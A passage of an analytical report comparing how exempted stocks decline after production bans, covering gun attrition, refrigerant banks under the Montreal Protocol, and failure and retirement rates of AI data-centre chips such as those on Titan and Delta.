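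Okur's own estimate for New Zealand mistakenly applies a 1% annual loss only once, instead of every year. Okur starts from about 1.64 million guns imported since 1880, subtracts 61,441 collected in a buyback and amnesty, and then takes off 1%, which leaves 1.56 million. Adding Okur's later import figures to the 1 million guns that an official inquiry estimated for 1996, and subtracting 1% each year, gives about 1.27 million.

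### What surveys can and cannot tell

Surveys of gun ownership are too imprecise to measure attrition. In principle, one could compare two surveys taken ten years apart and attribute to attrition any difference that production doesn't explain. But *The Stock and Flow of U.S. Firearms* (Azrael, Hepburn and colleagues, 2017), which used a 2015 survey of 3,949 American adults, estimated that civilians owned 265 million guns, with a confidence interval of 245 to 285 million. A 1% annual loss would be only 2.65 million guns.

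Comparisons over time are worse. The same research group had estimated 283 million guns in 2004, so the stock apparently fell by 18 million by 2015, even though Americans bought many millions of new guns in between. *The Number and Type of Private Firearms in the United States* (Berrigan, Azrael and Miller, 2022) estimates that the stock had risen to 326 million by 2019. That is 61 million more than in 2015, but manufacturers and importers were adding only about 13 million a year, so the estimates, taken literally, imply a negative attrition rate.

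Global totals have a similar problem. In 2007 the Small Arms Survey noted that losing 1% of the world's 875 million guns each year would remove more than 8 million, against about 7 million new ones, so the stock would be shrinking. By 2017 its estimate had risen to 1,013 million (Karp 2018, *Global Breakdown of Firearms Numbers*). The Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* lists 857 million of these as belonging to civilians, 133 million to armed forces and 23 million to police. To grow that much while losing 1% a year, the stock would have needed more than 20 million new guns annually. Production may have been far higher than the 2007 estimate, guns may last longer than the 100 years that a 1% loss rate implies, or the later count may have found guns that the earlier one missed. Probably all three played some part.

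Surveys provide a little more evidence of how old the guns in American homes are. Azrael and colleagues estimate that owners had acquired about 70 million of their guns in the previous five years. The other 195 million or so, nearly three quarters of the total, had been with the same owner for longer. Half of owners had acquired none of their current guns in those five years.

These figures measure time with the present owner, so the guns themselves are older. Among owners' most recent acquisitions, about three in ten of those made in the previous two years were second-hand, as were four in ten of those made more than five years before. Of the second-hand guns in that earlier group, 40% were inherited. When a family member dies, their gun often passes to a new owner, whereas a car or fridge might be scrapped.

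### What crime guns show

Even if most guns are old, police data suggest that a ban on new sales that exempted them might not take decades to have much effect. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) traces guns that police recover and measures "time-to-crime", the time from a gun's last known purchase from a licensed dealer to its recovery. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports a median of 4.2 years in 2017, 2.1 in 2021 and 2.9 in 2023. For guns recovered in 2022 and 2023, the median was 2.3 years for pistols, 4.3 for rifles, 7.0 for shotguns and 8.8 for revolvers.

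In 2023, 49% of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer had been sold by a dealer within the previous three years. The about 57 million new guns from those three years made up only around 15% of the US stock. The comparison is rough, but recently sold guns clearly make up a far larger share of guns used in crime than of the stock. A ban on new sales might therefore affect crime sooner than the slow decline of the stock implies.

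It is hard to say how much sooner, because time-to-crime describes where criminals' guns come from while new ones are on sale. It doesn't mean that a gun stops being dangerous after three years. If dealers stopped selling new guns, some of the people who would have used a new pistol would find an old one. The median time-to-crime also halved between 2017 and 2021, when sales surged, as one would expect if it mostly reflects how many new guns are around.

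The measure also understates the age of some guns and omits others. The clock starts at the last dealer sale, so a forty-year-old revolver bought from a pawnbroker last year counts as one year old. Pawnbrokers sold 23% of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer. About a fifth of traces in 2023 did not identify a buyer, and these may well include many of the oldest guns, whose paperwork has disappeared. Guns assembled at home from kits or printed parts have no dealer sale to count from. A gun appears in the data only if police recover it and request a trace. David Hemenway, another Harvard researcher, told The Trace that most guns used in killings are not brand new.

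### Old guns still work, if there is ammunition

Guns hardly become obsolete, because their job has barely changed. By 1900, manufacturers had combined metal cartridges, smokeless powder and repeating mechanisms. Several companies still make versions of a pistol that the US Army adopted in 1911, and one from the first batch is no less deadly than the latest model.

Armies replace old guns because a soldier with a bolt-action rifle is at a disadvantage against one with an automatic, but the old guns may stay in use. In 2007, the Small Arms Survey reported that armies, police and militias in Africa, Asia and Latin America still used many rifles and revolvers from the first half of the twentieth century. It guessed that tens of millions of these older military guns still existed, perhaps more than a hundred million, and noted that they remained popular with civilian buyers.

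Some guns matter more to a regulator than others, though. Semi-automatic pistols made up about 26% of American civilians' guns in 2015 but 74% of the crime guns that ATF traced in 2022 and 2023. Rifles and shotguns made up more than half of the civilian stock but 16% of the traced guns. Exempting 50 million pistols from a rule meant to reduce street crime would therefore leave a much larger problem than exempting 50 million hunting rifles, even if both lasted equally long.

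Ammunition is the main limit on how long an old gun stays usable. Every shot uses up a cartridge, and unused cartridges age too. The propellant slowly breaks down, particularly in heat, and damp can ruin the primer, the small charge that ignites it. In cool, dry storage, cartridges can last for decades, well beyond the limit of about ten years that makers often suggest. Collectors still fire ammunition from the Second World War.

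In the 1990s, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that Americans owned enough guns for two centuries but only enough ammunition for about four years, and he proposed very heavy taxes on some kinds of ammunition. Restricting ammunition makes most sense where people shoot a lot. A sports club, or a militia that fires thousands of rounds a week, would soon run short if supplies stopped. But a murderer may need only one bullet, and a box of fifty could keep a pistol dangerous for a generation. Owners can also refill spent cartridge cases at home if they can get powder and primers. Restrictions would be most effective against old guns in unusual calibres that few factories still supply.

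### Removal by decision and removal by accident

Fissile material stays until someone removes it, but a few governments own nearly all of it, so a single agreement can remove a great deal. The 500 tonnes of Russian uranium, for example, came from one seller. Guns leave circulation gradually without any agreement, through millions of separate breakages, losses, seizures and surrenders, and no government has much control over the pace.

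Some apparent losses from the gun stock are only transfers. Cook counts illegal exports as attrition, but a pistol smuggled from Texas to Mexico still works. Azrael and colleagues estimate that thieves take about 500,000 guns a year from American owners, and those guns go to the people lawmakers least want to have them. People who give up guns often sell them or give them away, so those guns remain in the stock.

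Governments can speed up the loss of guns by destroying them. *Completing the Count* lists 643,726 civilian guns that Australia destroyed in 1997 and 1998, after it banned most semi-automatic rifles. Because of the ban, owners could not simply use the buyback money to replace the guns they had handed in. American buybacks usually don't prevent such replacement, and Cook and Pollack (2017), in *Reducing Access by Violent Offenders*, report that research has not found them effective at reducing gun violence. Worldwide, organised programmes destroyed at least 8.5 million guns between 1991 and 2006, by the Small Arms Survey's count. That is about 1% of the world's stock over fifteen years, an amount that ordinary attrition might remove in one year.

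New sales can also exceed the number of guns a buyback collects. New Zealand's buyback collected 61,441 guns between 2019 and 2021, but by Okur's figures the country imported about 105,000 over the same three years. Most of the collected guns were newly prohibited types, so replacing them with the imported guns may still have made the country safer.

*Disposing of Unwanted Firearms and Firearm Injury Prevention* (Humphreys and Wiebe, 2024) estimates that Americans had 378 million guns in 2022 and forecasts 565 million by 2034 if 1% leave circulation each year. Tripling the share leaving circulation to 3% a year would reduce the 2034 total by 115 million, but it would still be higher than in 2022.

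The forecast assumes that sales continue. If the United States had instead stopped all sales of new guns in 2022 and exempted guns already in private hands, a 1% annual loss would leave about 335 million guns in 2034. A 3% annual loss would leave about 262 million, still roughly one for every American adult.

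## Stocks that need refilling: refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment

A refrigerator or air conditioner cools by pumping a refrigerant round a closed loop. The refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates on the cold side and releases it as it condenses on the warm side. A machine needs more refrigerant only if it leaks, but many do. One that has lost too much stops cooling, so its owner may depend on fresh supplies as a gun owner depends on ammunition.

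The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, restricts three families of these chemicals. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone and warm the climate, and countries agreed to end nearly all production by 2010. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs, do less damage to ozone, and their production is due to end by 2030. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so countries agreed in Kigali in 2016 to amend the protocol to reduce them in steps. Manufacturers also used some of these chemicals to form the bubbles in insulating foam.

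The treaty limits what factories make and what countries import. It does not prohibit emissions from equipment that people already own.

### The bank and its yearly balance

The bank is the refrigerant or other chemical still held inside existing equipment and products. It changes each year like the balance of an account:

- Bank at end of year = bank at start − leaks − chemical in scrapped equipment + new filling
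- Emissions = leaks + whatever escapes from scrapped equipment + losses during manufacture and filling

New filling includes both the first charge in a new machine and top-ups for old ones.

Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, use a compact version:

- Bankₜ = (1 − RF) × Bankₜ₋₁ + (1 − DE) × Productionₜ
- Emissionsₜ = RF × Bankₜ₋₁ + DE × Productionₜ

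RF is the share of the existing bank that escapes in a year, and DE is the share of new production that escapes almost immediately. Ending production removes the second term of each line, but emissions from the bank continue.

The initial effect of a production ban therefore depends on what people use the chemical for. In the 1970s most CFC emissions came soon after production, because the main uses were spray cans, solvents and spray foam. A ban at that time would have stopped most emissions within a year or two. By the 1990s up to 90% of new CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, was going into banks, and most emissions came from existing equipment and foam, which a production ban did not cover.

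### Years for some equipment, decades for the rest

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes default figures for governments that have to estimate their emissions. Its 2006 guidelines for greenhouse gas inventories give these ranges:

| Equipment | Life in years | Yearly leak, as a share of the original charge |
|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | 12–20 | 0.1–0.5% |
| Car air conditioners | 9–16 | 10–20% |
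| Supermarket and other large shop systems | 7–15 | 10–35% |
| Air conditioners and heat pumps in homes and businesses | 10–20 | 1–10% |
| Chillers, which cool water for large buildings | 15–30 | 2–15% |

The lower ends of the ranges are meant for developed countries and the upper ends for developing ones. For polyurethane foam, the guidelines assume a lifetime of about 15 years in a refrigerator and 50 in a building panel.

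So "lasting years" fairly describes car air conditioners and supermarket systems, but chillers and building foam last for decades. The short-lived equipment disappears first, so the bank's overall loss rate falls over time. Suppose half of a bank escapes at 20% a year and the other half at 2%. The whole bank loses 11% in its first year, but after ten years it is losing only about 4% a year, because nearly 90% of what remains is in the slow half. A regulator who projected the first year's rate forward would expect the bank to empty much sooner than it would.

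The CFC-11 bank has followed this pattern. Most of what remains is in closed-cell foam, which loses an estimated 3.66% of its CFC-11 a year. At that rate, almost half is left after twenty years.

### Twenty years after production ends

Suppose a country's machines hold 1,000 tonnes of a refrigerant on the day production ends. Each year they leak 10% of what they hold, and their owners then scrap 5% of the machines. Half of the refrigerant in scrapped machines escapes, and a waste plant destroys the other half.

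In the first year, 100 tonnes leak out. The scrapped machines hold another 45 tonnes, of which 22.5 escape. Emissions therefore total 122.5 tonnes, and ending production has not yet reduced them. Later emissions depend on whether owners can refill the machines they keep.

| Refilling | Tonnes left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Tonnes released over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
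| None | 457 | 209 | 44 | 808 |
| As much as owners want | 774 | 599 | 358 | 1,572 |
| Only with refrigerant from scrapped machines | 590 | 349 | 122 | 878 |

With unlimited refilling, the bank shrinks only as fast as owners scrap machines. Keeping the remaining machines full takes 95 tonnes of refrigerant in the first year and about 1,220 tonnes over the twenty years, more than all the machines held at the start. This refrigerant has to come from stockpiles, imports or production allowed under an exception to the ban. Releases are almost twice as high as with no refilling.

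The last row shows what happens if technicians recover all the refrigerant from scrapped machines and put it into others. Leaks are then the only loss, but they remove 10% of the refrigerant each year, so the number of full machines has to fall by 10% a year too. Owners would need to scrap machines twice as fast as they otherwise would to keep the rest running. After twenty years, 12% of the machines could be full, compared with 36% if owners could buy all the refrigerant they wanted.

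The first row is slightly unrealistic, because a machine usually stops cooling long before it is empty. If the machines in the example fail after losing 30% of their charge, all of those without refills stop working in the fourth year, with more than half of the original refrigerant still inside them. Their owners would then probably scrap them early. The effect on the ozone layer would depend on whether someone collects the refrigerant first, because early scrapping can also release it sooner.

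### Measuring the CFC bank

Nobody can directly measure how much refrigerant the world's equipment holds, and for years the two main ways of estimating it gave different results. The top-down method adds up the refrigerant that factories have reported making and subtracts the amount that has escaped, which scientists infer from measurements of the air. The bottom-up method counts sales of each kind of product and applies a leak rate to each.

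The top-down method is sensitive to small errors because the bank is a small difference between two large numbers. If factories made 100 tonnes and 90 escaped, 10 remain. If they actually made 105, 15 remain, so a 5% error in production changes the bank by 50%. Lickley and colleagues found an effect of about this size for CFC-11.

The answer also depends on how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere. If it breaks down quickly, factories and equipment must have emitted more to produce the measured concentrations, which leaves less in the bank. The top-down estimate for 2010 is an empty bank if the atmospheric lifetime is 45 years, but about a million tonnes if lifetimes average 63 years.

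The 2020 study combined the two methods with Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it using observations. Lickley and colleagues set ranges for past production, immediate losses and leaks from each type of product. They drew a million combinations from these ranges and calculated the yearly emissions each implied. They compared the results with emissions inferred from air measurements since 1980, then drew a new sample of 100,000 from the combinations, favouring those that fitted best. The spread of bank sizes in that sample shows how uncertain the estimate is.

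The banks were larger than recent UN scientific assessments had suggested, partly because factories had probably made about 13% more CFC-11 than the assessments assumed. Lickley and colleagues also found that a substantial amount of CFC-12 probably remained in the bank, which the 2018 assessment had treated as exhausted.

They also estimated that if nobody recovered these banks, chlorine and bromine over Antarctica would return to their 1980 level in 2080, compared with 2074 if every bank had vanished in 2020 and 2067 if they had vanished in 2000. The banks that existed in 2000 would warm the climate over the century as much as 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would. About 25 billion tonnes of that, most of the potential saving, had escaped by 2020, leaving 9 billion. These figures are upper limits on what recovery could achieve, because no programme could collect everything.

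### How an exempted stock can hide new production

A year later, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) revised the estimates again in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*. Instead of assuming the atmospheric lifetimes, they estimated them together with the banks. They found shorter lifetimes, about 49 years for CFC-11 and 85 for CFC-12, which meant that total emissions must have been higher than many earlier estimates. Meanwhile, emissions from the banks were falling quickly.

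| Thousand tonnes a year | From banks, 2002–2012 | Total, 2002–2012 | From banks, 2014–2016 | Total, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 66 | 67 | 54 | 78 |
| CFC-12 | 92 | 92 | 43 | 59 |

In the first period, banks could account for essentially all the emissions of both gases. In the second, they could not account for about 23,000 tonnes of CFC-11 emissions a year (95% interval 14,000 to 36,000). The most likely source is new production that violated the treaty. The gap for CFC-12 was about 18,000 tonnes, but its interval just included zero.

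Other researchers had already traced part of the rise in CFC-11 to eastern China. The violation was detectable because total emissions rose. If illegal production had only offset the decline in emissions from the bank, the total would have stayed level and the violation would have been much harder to spot. Exempting old stock therefore makes enforcement harder in a way that the stock's rate of decline doesn't capture. As long as legal emissions continue, inspectors need a good estimate of them to recognise illegal ones. Illegal production can also enlarge the bank. In the 2020 study's scenario for CFC-11, it added about 140,000 tonnes, mostly in products that would leak for years after the factories stopped.

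Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, extended the method to more chemicals. They again found that banks were probably larger than earlier assessments suggested and that production was probably higher than reported, by 9% for CFC-12 and as much as 50% for one of the halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. By then, HCFCs made up about 77% of the banked material by weight, but CFC-11 and CFC-12 still accounted for half of the banks' warming effect and nearly half of their potential to destroy ozone.

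They also tested the assumption that owners scrap all equipment of a given type at the same age. For CFC-12, this produced a dip in emissions that did not appear in the measurements, which suggests that owners scrap equipment over a range of ages. For CFC-11, it raised the estimated bank in 2020 by about 25%, even though the estimate drew on decades of air measurements.

### Newer refrigerants and foams

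The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), which advises governments on the treaty, describes a new model of emissions of HCFC-141b, a chemical used mainly to make foam. The model uses only production, leak tests and product lifetimes, so air measurements provide an independent check on it. Its estimates are generally somewhat low but follow the trend in measured emissions well until 2017, when the two diverge. Either someone is emitting HCFC-141b that does not appear in reported production, or the model has a flaw that did not matter earlier.

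China issued no quota for producing HCFC-141b in 2026, and the panel expects supply to end. The bank, meaning the HCFC-141b still held in existing products, will last much longer. The new model projects a slower decline in the bank than the UN's 2022 scientific assessment did, and by 2040 most of it will be in spray foam and panels inside buildings. Extracting it before demolition would probably cost more than collecting refrigerant from old refrigerators.

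A separate exemption makes atmospheric measurements harder to interpret. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because governments assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines these emissions, which add to those from banks. The next full UN assessment of ozone science is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

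HFC banks are at an earlier stage. Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries must cut HFC production and consumption by 70% by 2029 and 85% by 2036, while many developing countries make a first cut of 10% in 2029. The panel expects the cuts to limit the supply of new refrigerant for servicing current equipment, which makes recovery and reuse more important. Better management of refrigerants from installation to disposal could halve projected emissions in 2050, but data on how much technicians now recover are patchy.

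### Refilling as a point of control

A government that exempts old equipment from a ban can still limit how long the exemption is useful by controlling the supplies the equipment needs. The European Union and the United States did this differently with HCFC-22, once the usual refrigerant in home air conditioners. The EU prohibited refilling with newly made HCFCs from 2010 and with recycled ones from 2015. The United States let companies produce and import HCFC-22 for servicing until 2020, and still lets owners use recovered supplies. Neither required owners to switch off working machines, but a slow leak became a much more serious problem for owners in the EU than for those in the United States.

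The panel reports that California and New York have since restricted HFC refills for certain equipment, and that California's ban began in 2025. Production limits can also affect old equipment, even without a rule about servicing. HFC fire-protection systems now cost more to refill and maintain, because producers with a limited allowance prefer to make chemicals that use up less of it.

Owners can adapt by repairing leaks, buying recovered refrigerant or converting a machine to a different refrigerant. Suppliers sell blends for converting equipment that runs on older HFCs. Conversion keeps the machine in use but removes the restricted chemical, so a regulator may welcome it.

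Restricting refills works best on equipment that leaks a lot. A supermarket system that loses 20% of its original charge a year will have lost 30% in eighteen months. A household refrigerator that loses 0.5% a year would take sixty years to lose that much, far longer than it is likely to last, so its owner would never notice a ban on refills. Insulating foam is never refilled. For refrigerators and foam, the main chance to prevent emissions comes at disposal. Japan requires recyclers to collect and destroy the fluorinated gases in old appliances, and in 2024 they removed 164 tonnes from foam.

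Halon 1301 puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds, and the equipment that uses it is too important to lose. Production of halon 1301 for fire protection has ended, so airlines refill their systems from the existing stock. The panel estimates that the world still has about 31,000 tonnes, but most of it is in installations whose owners intend to keep it. When one of those systems leaks or goes off, its owner buys a refill from the available supply, which therefore shrinks faster than the total. In 2015 the panel expected the available supply to run out between 2036 and 2056, but it now expects that to happen between 2031 and 2039.

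As supplies tighten, owners strip old equipment to keep other equipment going. Ships have been arriving at breaking yards without their halon cylinders, either because the owners had kept them as spares for the rest of the fleet or because thieves had taken them. Cutting off an input is a credible threat only if the government is prepared to see the equipment stop, and governments may give way. In 2025 the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, raised the possibility of an essential-use exemption, which would allow new halon production for cargo holds.

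Destroying a recovered chemical guarantees that it will never escape, but reusing it reduces the demand for new production. The panel's fire-protection experts worry that carbon credits for destroying HFCs will lead to the loss of material that existing systems need.

### What an old AI chip needs

AI chips also depend on continuing inputs, chiefly electricity, spare parts and software support, but none of these is specific to old chips in the way CFC-12 is specific to old refrigerators. New refrigerators don't use CFC-12, so a government can cut off the supply to old machines without affecting new ones.

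Electricity is the least selective of the three. A 2020 chip and a 2026 chip run on the same supply, as does everything else on the grid. An electricity tax would add more to the cost of each calculation on an old, inefficient chip, but it would also raise costs for the new chips that the government wants people to use instead. Cutting power to a particular data centre would work only if officials knew that it housed exempted chips, in which case they could regulate the chips directly.

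Many spare parts, such as fans, power supplies and cables, fit a wide range of servers. Parts that fit only one generation would be easier to restrict. Even if they were restricted, an owner with thousands of identical chips could take parts from the broken ones, as shipowners do with halon cylinders, and the stock would shrink gradually.

Of the things an AI chip depends on, software is the most like a refrigerant. A chip needs drivers and other programs written for its design, usually by the company that made it, and makers eventually stop supporting old designs. But software does not leak away as refrigerant does, so an owner who keeps a working copy can run the same models for as long as the chip lasts. Without updates, the chip may not run some newer programs and its security flaws will not be fixed, which matters more to a cloud company with outside customers than to someone running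 one model in private.

Engineers could design new chips to need a consumable input. With offline licensing, for example, each chip would need a digital permit that a regulator could refuse to renew. Governments would then have roughly as much control over new chips as they have over supermarket refrigerators that leak and need refilling. The exempted chips, made without the licensing hardware, would keep working without permits.

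## How long AI chips physically last

An exempted chip that needs no permit can keep running until it breaks or its owner gives it up. Estimates of how long chips last vary widely. One economic model assumes that 30% of AI computing capacity disappears each year, while the operators of one research cluster replaced fewer than 1% of their chips a year. Most of the gap arises because the estimates count different things.

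### Errors, crashes and dead chips

A data-centre GPU is a module with a processor, stacks of memory beside it, and a circuit board that powers them and connects them to a host server. Any of these parts can go wrong, but most faults are temporary.

A memory error occurs when a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Error-correcting circuits can repair one flipped bit, but if two flip close together, the circuits can only detect the error, and the program using that memory usually crashes. A100s and H100s can then swap the faulty row for a spare at the next restart. Each chip can do this up to 512 times, so it can survive many of these errors before it needs replacing.

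A GPU can also "fall off the bus", meaning the host server can no longer communicate with it. Sometimes the cause is a software bug and a restart fixes it, and sometimes it is a poor electrical connection. Chips heat up under load and cool when idle, and because their parts expand by different amounts, repeated cycles can loosen connections. Small components on the board, such as resistors, can also fail and stop the board from working even though the processor is intact.

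Errors rarely disable a chip permanently. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. Its logs recorded 14,821 critical errors on 448 A100s over 895 days, about 33 per chip. In that time the operators replaced four A100s, all because they would no longer start. About 60% of the errors came from the unit that manages access to memory, and a bug in a user's program can trigger such errors. Another quarter came from a small helper processor that sometimes stops responding until someone resets the GPU.

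Recovery can still be slow. Staff needed 23 hours to clear a server of other jobs and restart it after one helper-processor error, though after a memory error on an H100, the server was back in two minutes. On average, Delta's A100 servers were available 99.4% of the time.

Large training runs make faults look more serious, because thousands of chips exchange results after every step and a fault in one can stop them all. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. If each of those 220 interruptions had meant a dead chip, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year.

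But Meta's list gives the reasons training stopped, not how many of the GPUs returned to service after a reset or repair. Training resumed each time from a saved copy of the model, and Meta still used more than 90% of the time productively. The critical errors on Delta can't all have been permanent failures either, because they averaged 13 a year for each A100.

### What the operators counted

| Fleet | Period | What happened | Implied yearly rate |
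|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, 18,688 GPUs at a time | 2012–2019 | 4,220 failures among GPUs installed before 2016 | about 4% |
| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | 4 replaced | 0.4% |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | 2 replaced | 0.8% |
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 148 interruptions blamed on faulty GPUs | at most about 6% |

Only the Delta figures in the table directly count replaced chips, but they rest on very few cases. If chips fail independently of one another, four replacements are consistent with a true rate of 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s. The range for the H100s is 0.1% to 3%. The claim that modern chips fail at under 1% a year is therefore fairly secure for Delta's A100s but unproven for its H100s.

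Delta also used its chips fairly lightly. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, whereas a company training a large model tries to keep its chips busy almost continuously. The counts begin after a test period in which the operators found and replaced faulty hardware. The H100 data cover only 146 days, which is too short to show how those chips age.

H100s may need replacing more often than A100s. Cui and colleagues found that an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years of operation, compared with once every 32 years for an A100. An H100 on Delta has 2.4 times as much memory as an A100 but no more spare rows. The swap to a spare row failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s, and the two H100s that the operators replaced both had this problem. Other parts of the H100 were more reliable than the A100's, though.

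There is much less evidence from Summit, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer that ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to buy another 27,000 to replace them. This makes very high attrition unlikely, though it isn't a count of failures. If 30% had failed each year, keeping Summit full would have taken almost 50,000 replacements over six years. At 1% a year, it would have taken about 1,600, which an outsider could easily miss.

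### Titan's 2.8 years

The 30% rate comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. *GATE* bases the rate on Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, and reports that Titan's GPUs lasted around 2.8 years on average before failing. That lifespan implies an annual loss of about 36% (1/2.8), but the model uses 30%.

That calculation is wrong because it treats 2.8 years as the average life of all Titan's GPUs, including those that never failed, and the failure records rule this out. Titan held 18,688 GPUs at a time, and more than 30,000 passed through it. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 100,000 GPU-years of operation, where a GPU-year is one GPU in service for one year. At a failure rate of 30% a year, that much service would have produced about 30,000 failures.

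In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) count 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. The other 15,099, or 78%, had not failed when last observed. Only a few of the GPUs installed later failed. Dividing failures by GPU-years gives a failure rate of roughly 4% a year.

So the 2.8 years is almost certainly the average age at failure of the minority that failed. That average was bound to be short because the machine ran for less than seven years. Similarly, if researchers followed a thousand forty-year-olds for six years, those who died would have lived about three years on average after joining the study, even though most forty-year-olds live for decades more.

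Even the 4% reflects a defect. The two main kinds of failure on Titan were double-bit memory errors and GPUs falling off the bus. According to Min and colleagues, both were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit boards. Off-the-bus failures peaked at about 3.5 years, as did the first of two waves of double-bit errors, which is what one would expect from a fault that takes a few years to show.

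*GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on Titan* describes a sharp rise in GPU-related job failures in 2015, after which Oak Ridge decided to replace about half the GPUs. *GATE* acknowledges that the replacements lasted much longer but still bases its rate on the 2.8 years. Titan shut down in the summer of 2019, so the replacements were in use for at most three and a half years.

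Ostrouchov and colleagues found that reliability also depended heavily on how well the machine carried heat away, and was related to how it scheduled jobs. Cold air entered each cabinet at the bottom and had warmed by the time it reached the top. By Goedecke's reading of the survival curves, more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom section survived three years. After six years, survival there was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst. These six-year rates correspond to average losses of less than 2% and about 8% a year for the same model of GPU.

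Oak Ridge removed more than 11,000 GPUs from Titan before the machine closed. Many still worked, because Oak Ridge replaced suspect boards in bulk, but a regulator might care about every removal. Counting them all as losses gives a rate of about 10% a year. That is a reasonable worst case for a GPU model with a serious manufacturing defect, and it is only a third of the rate in *GATE*.

Obsolescence can't justify the 30% rate either, because the model has a separate variable for improvements in new hardware. At that rate, with no new chips, half the world's AI computing capacity would disappear in about two years.

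### The claim that chips last one to three years

A second pessimistic estimate, which Kshirsagar and many sceptics of AI spending have relied on, is that chips under heavy load last one to three years. Goedecke traces it to a Tom's Hardware article, whose source was a social media post by an anonymous investor called Tech Fund. The investor quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google.

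The architect said of chips that had been in constant heavy use for a year or two, "I think the lifespan will be three years at ...", but gave no failure data. As people repeated the claim, the year or two of heavy use became a lifespan of one to two years, with three as the best case.

The quotation seems to come from a paid interview. Tech Fund had posted similar screenshots credited to Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. Goedecke points out that this work rewards people for sounding confident, and that someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would probably have given it. The architect may well have relevant experience, but a guess in an interview is weak evidence compared with records covering thousands of GPUs.

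Operators' public statements, however, suggest that AI chips can last more than five years. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at 100% utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired an A100 server, more than five years after it began offering them.

Eight-year-old chips in heavy use are enough to refute the architect's claim, which was about a maximum lifespan. The companies' statements are much less useful for estimating what share of chips fail each year. A working eight-year-old TPU doesn't show how many others from the same batch have failed, and Amazon could have replaced individual GPUs inside servers that it never retired. The statements also need some caution because cloud companies benefit when investors believe that chips last.

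### When clouds and software dropped old chips

The dates when cloud companies retire old chips give another rough check. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud planned to retire its machines with K80 and P100 chips in August and September 2023. Azure retired its main V100 machines in September 2025.

| Nvidia chip | Launched | Withdrawn by Azure | Approximate age of the design |
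|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 2023 | 9 years |
| P100 | 2016 | 2023 | 7 years |
| V100 | 2017 | 2025 | 8 years |

Like the A100's age, these ages are counted from the design's launch, so Azure's own chips were younger. Withdrawal is also a business decision. A cloud company retires a whole class of machine on one day, including working units, and another company may keep the same chip. WhiteFiber's *Understanding GPU lifecycle*, an undated post by a firm that sells computing services, describes IBM and Google as still renting out P100s.

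The dates do show that enough old chips survived to support a commercial service. A fleet bought in 2016 that lost 30% of its chips every year would have shrunk to 8% by 2023, and few companies would keep selling access to what was left.

In August 2025, about eight years after the V100's launch, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation of chips in version 13 of CUDA, its main programming software. Owners can keep running their V100s on version 12.

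### A range for the physical retirement rate

A defensible estimate is that 0.5% to 5% of data-centre chips are physically lost each year in their first six or seven years, most likely 1% to 2%. Delta's A100s were lost at slightly under 0.5% a year, but they were in use only about half the time and had already been through testing. The loss rate for the best-cooled GPUs on Titan was a little under 2% a year. The top of the range allows for heavier use, poor cooling and some defective parts, and is close to Titan's overall rate. Meta's 6% is just above the range, but it counts every GPU blamed for an interruption as dead and comes from the first part of the chips' lives, when defective units tend to show up.

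| Yearly loss | Still working after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% |
| 2% | 94% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% (serious defect) | 73% | 59% |
| 30% (*GATE*) | 34% | 17% |

The range is less certain for the newest chips, which draw much more power than an A100 and so produce more heat. It may also be too low for very old chips, because public failure records stop at about seven years and Titan's losses were concentrated in its later years. Researchers still depend heavily on Titan's records, which describe hardware from 2012. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026), for example, uses them to train a neural network to predict GPU failures.

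At 2% a year, about 18.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still work at the end of 2028, compared with 14.6 million at the 10% rate in the earlier example. Unless the chips have a defect as serious as Titan's, owners would have to retire many working chips to reach a 10% annual rate.

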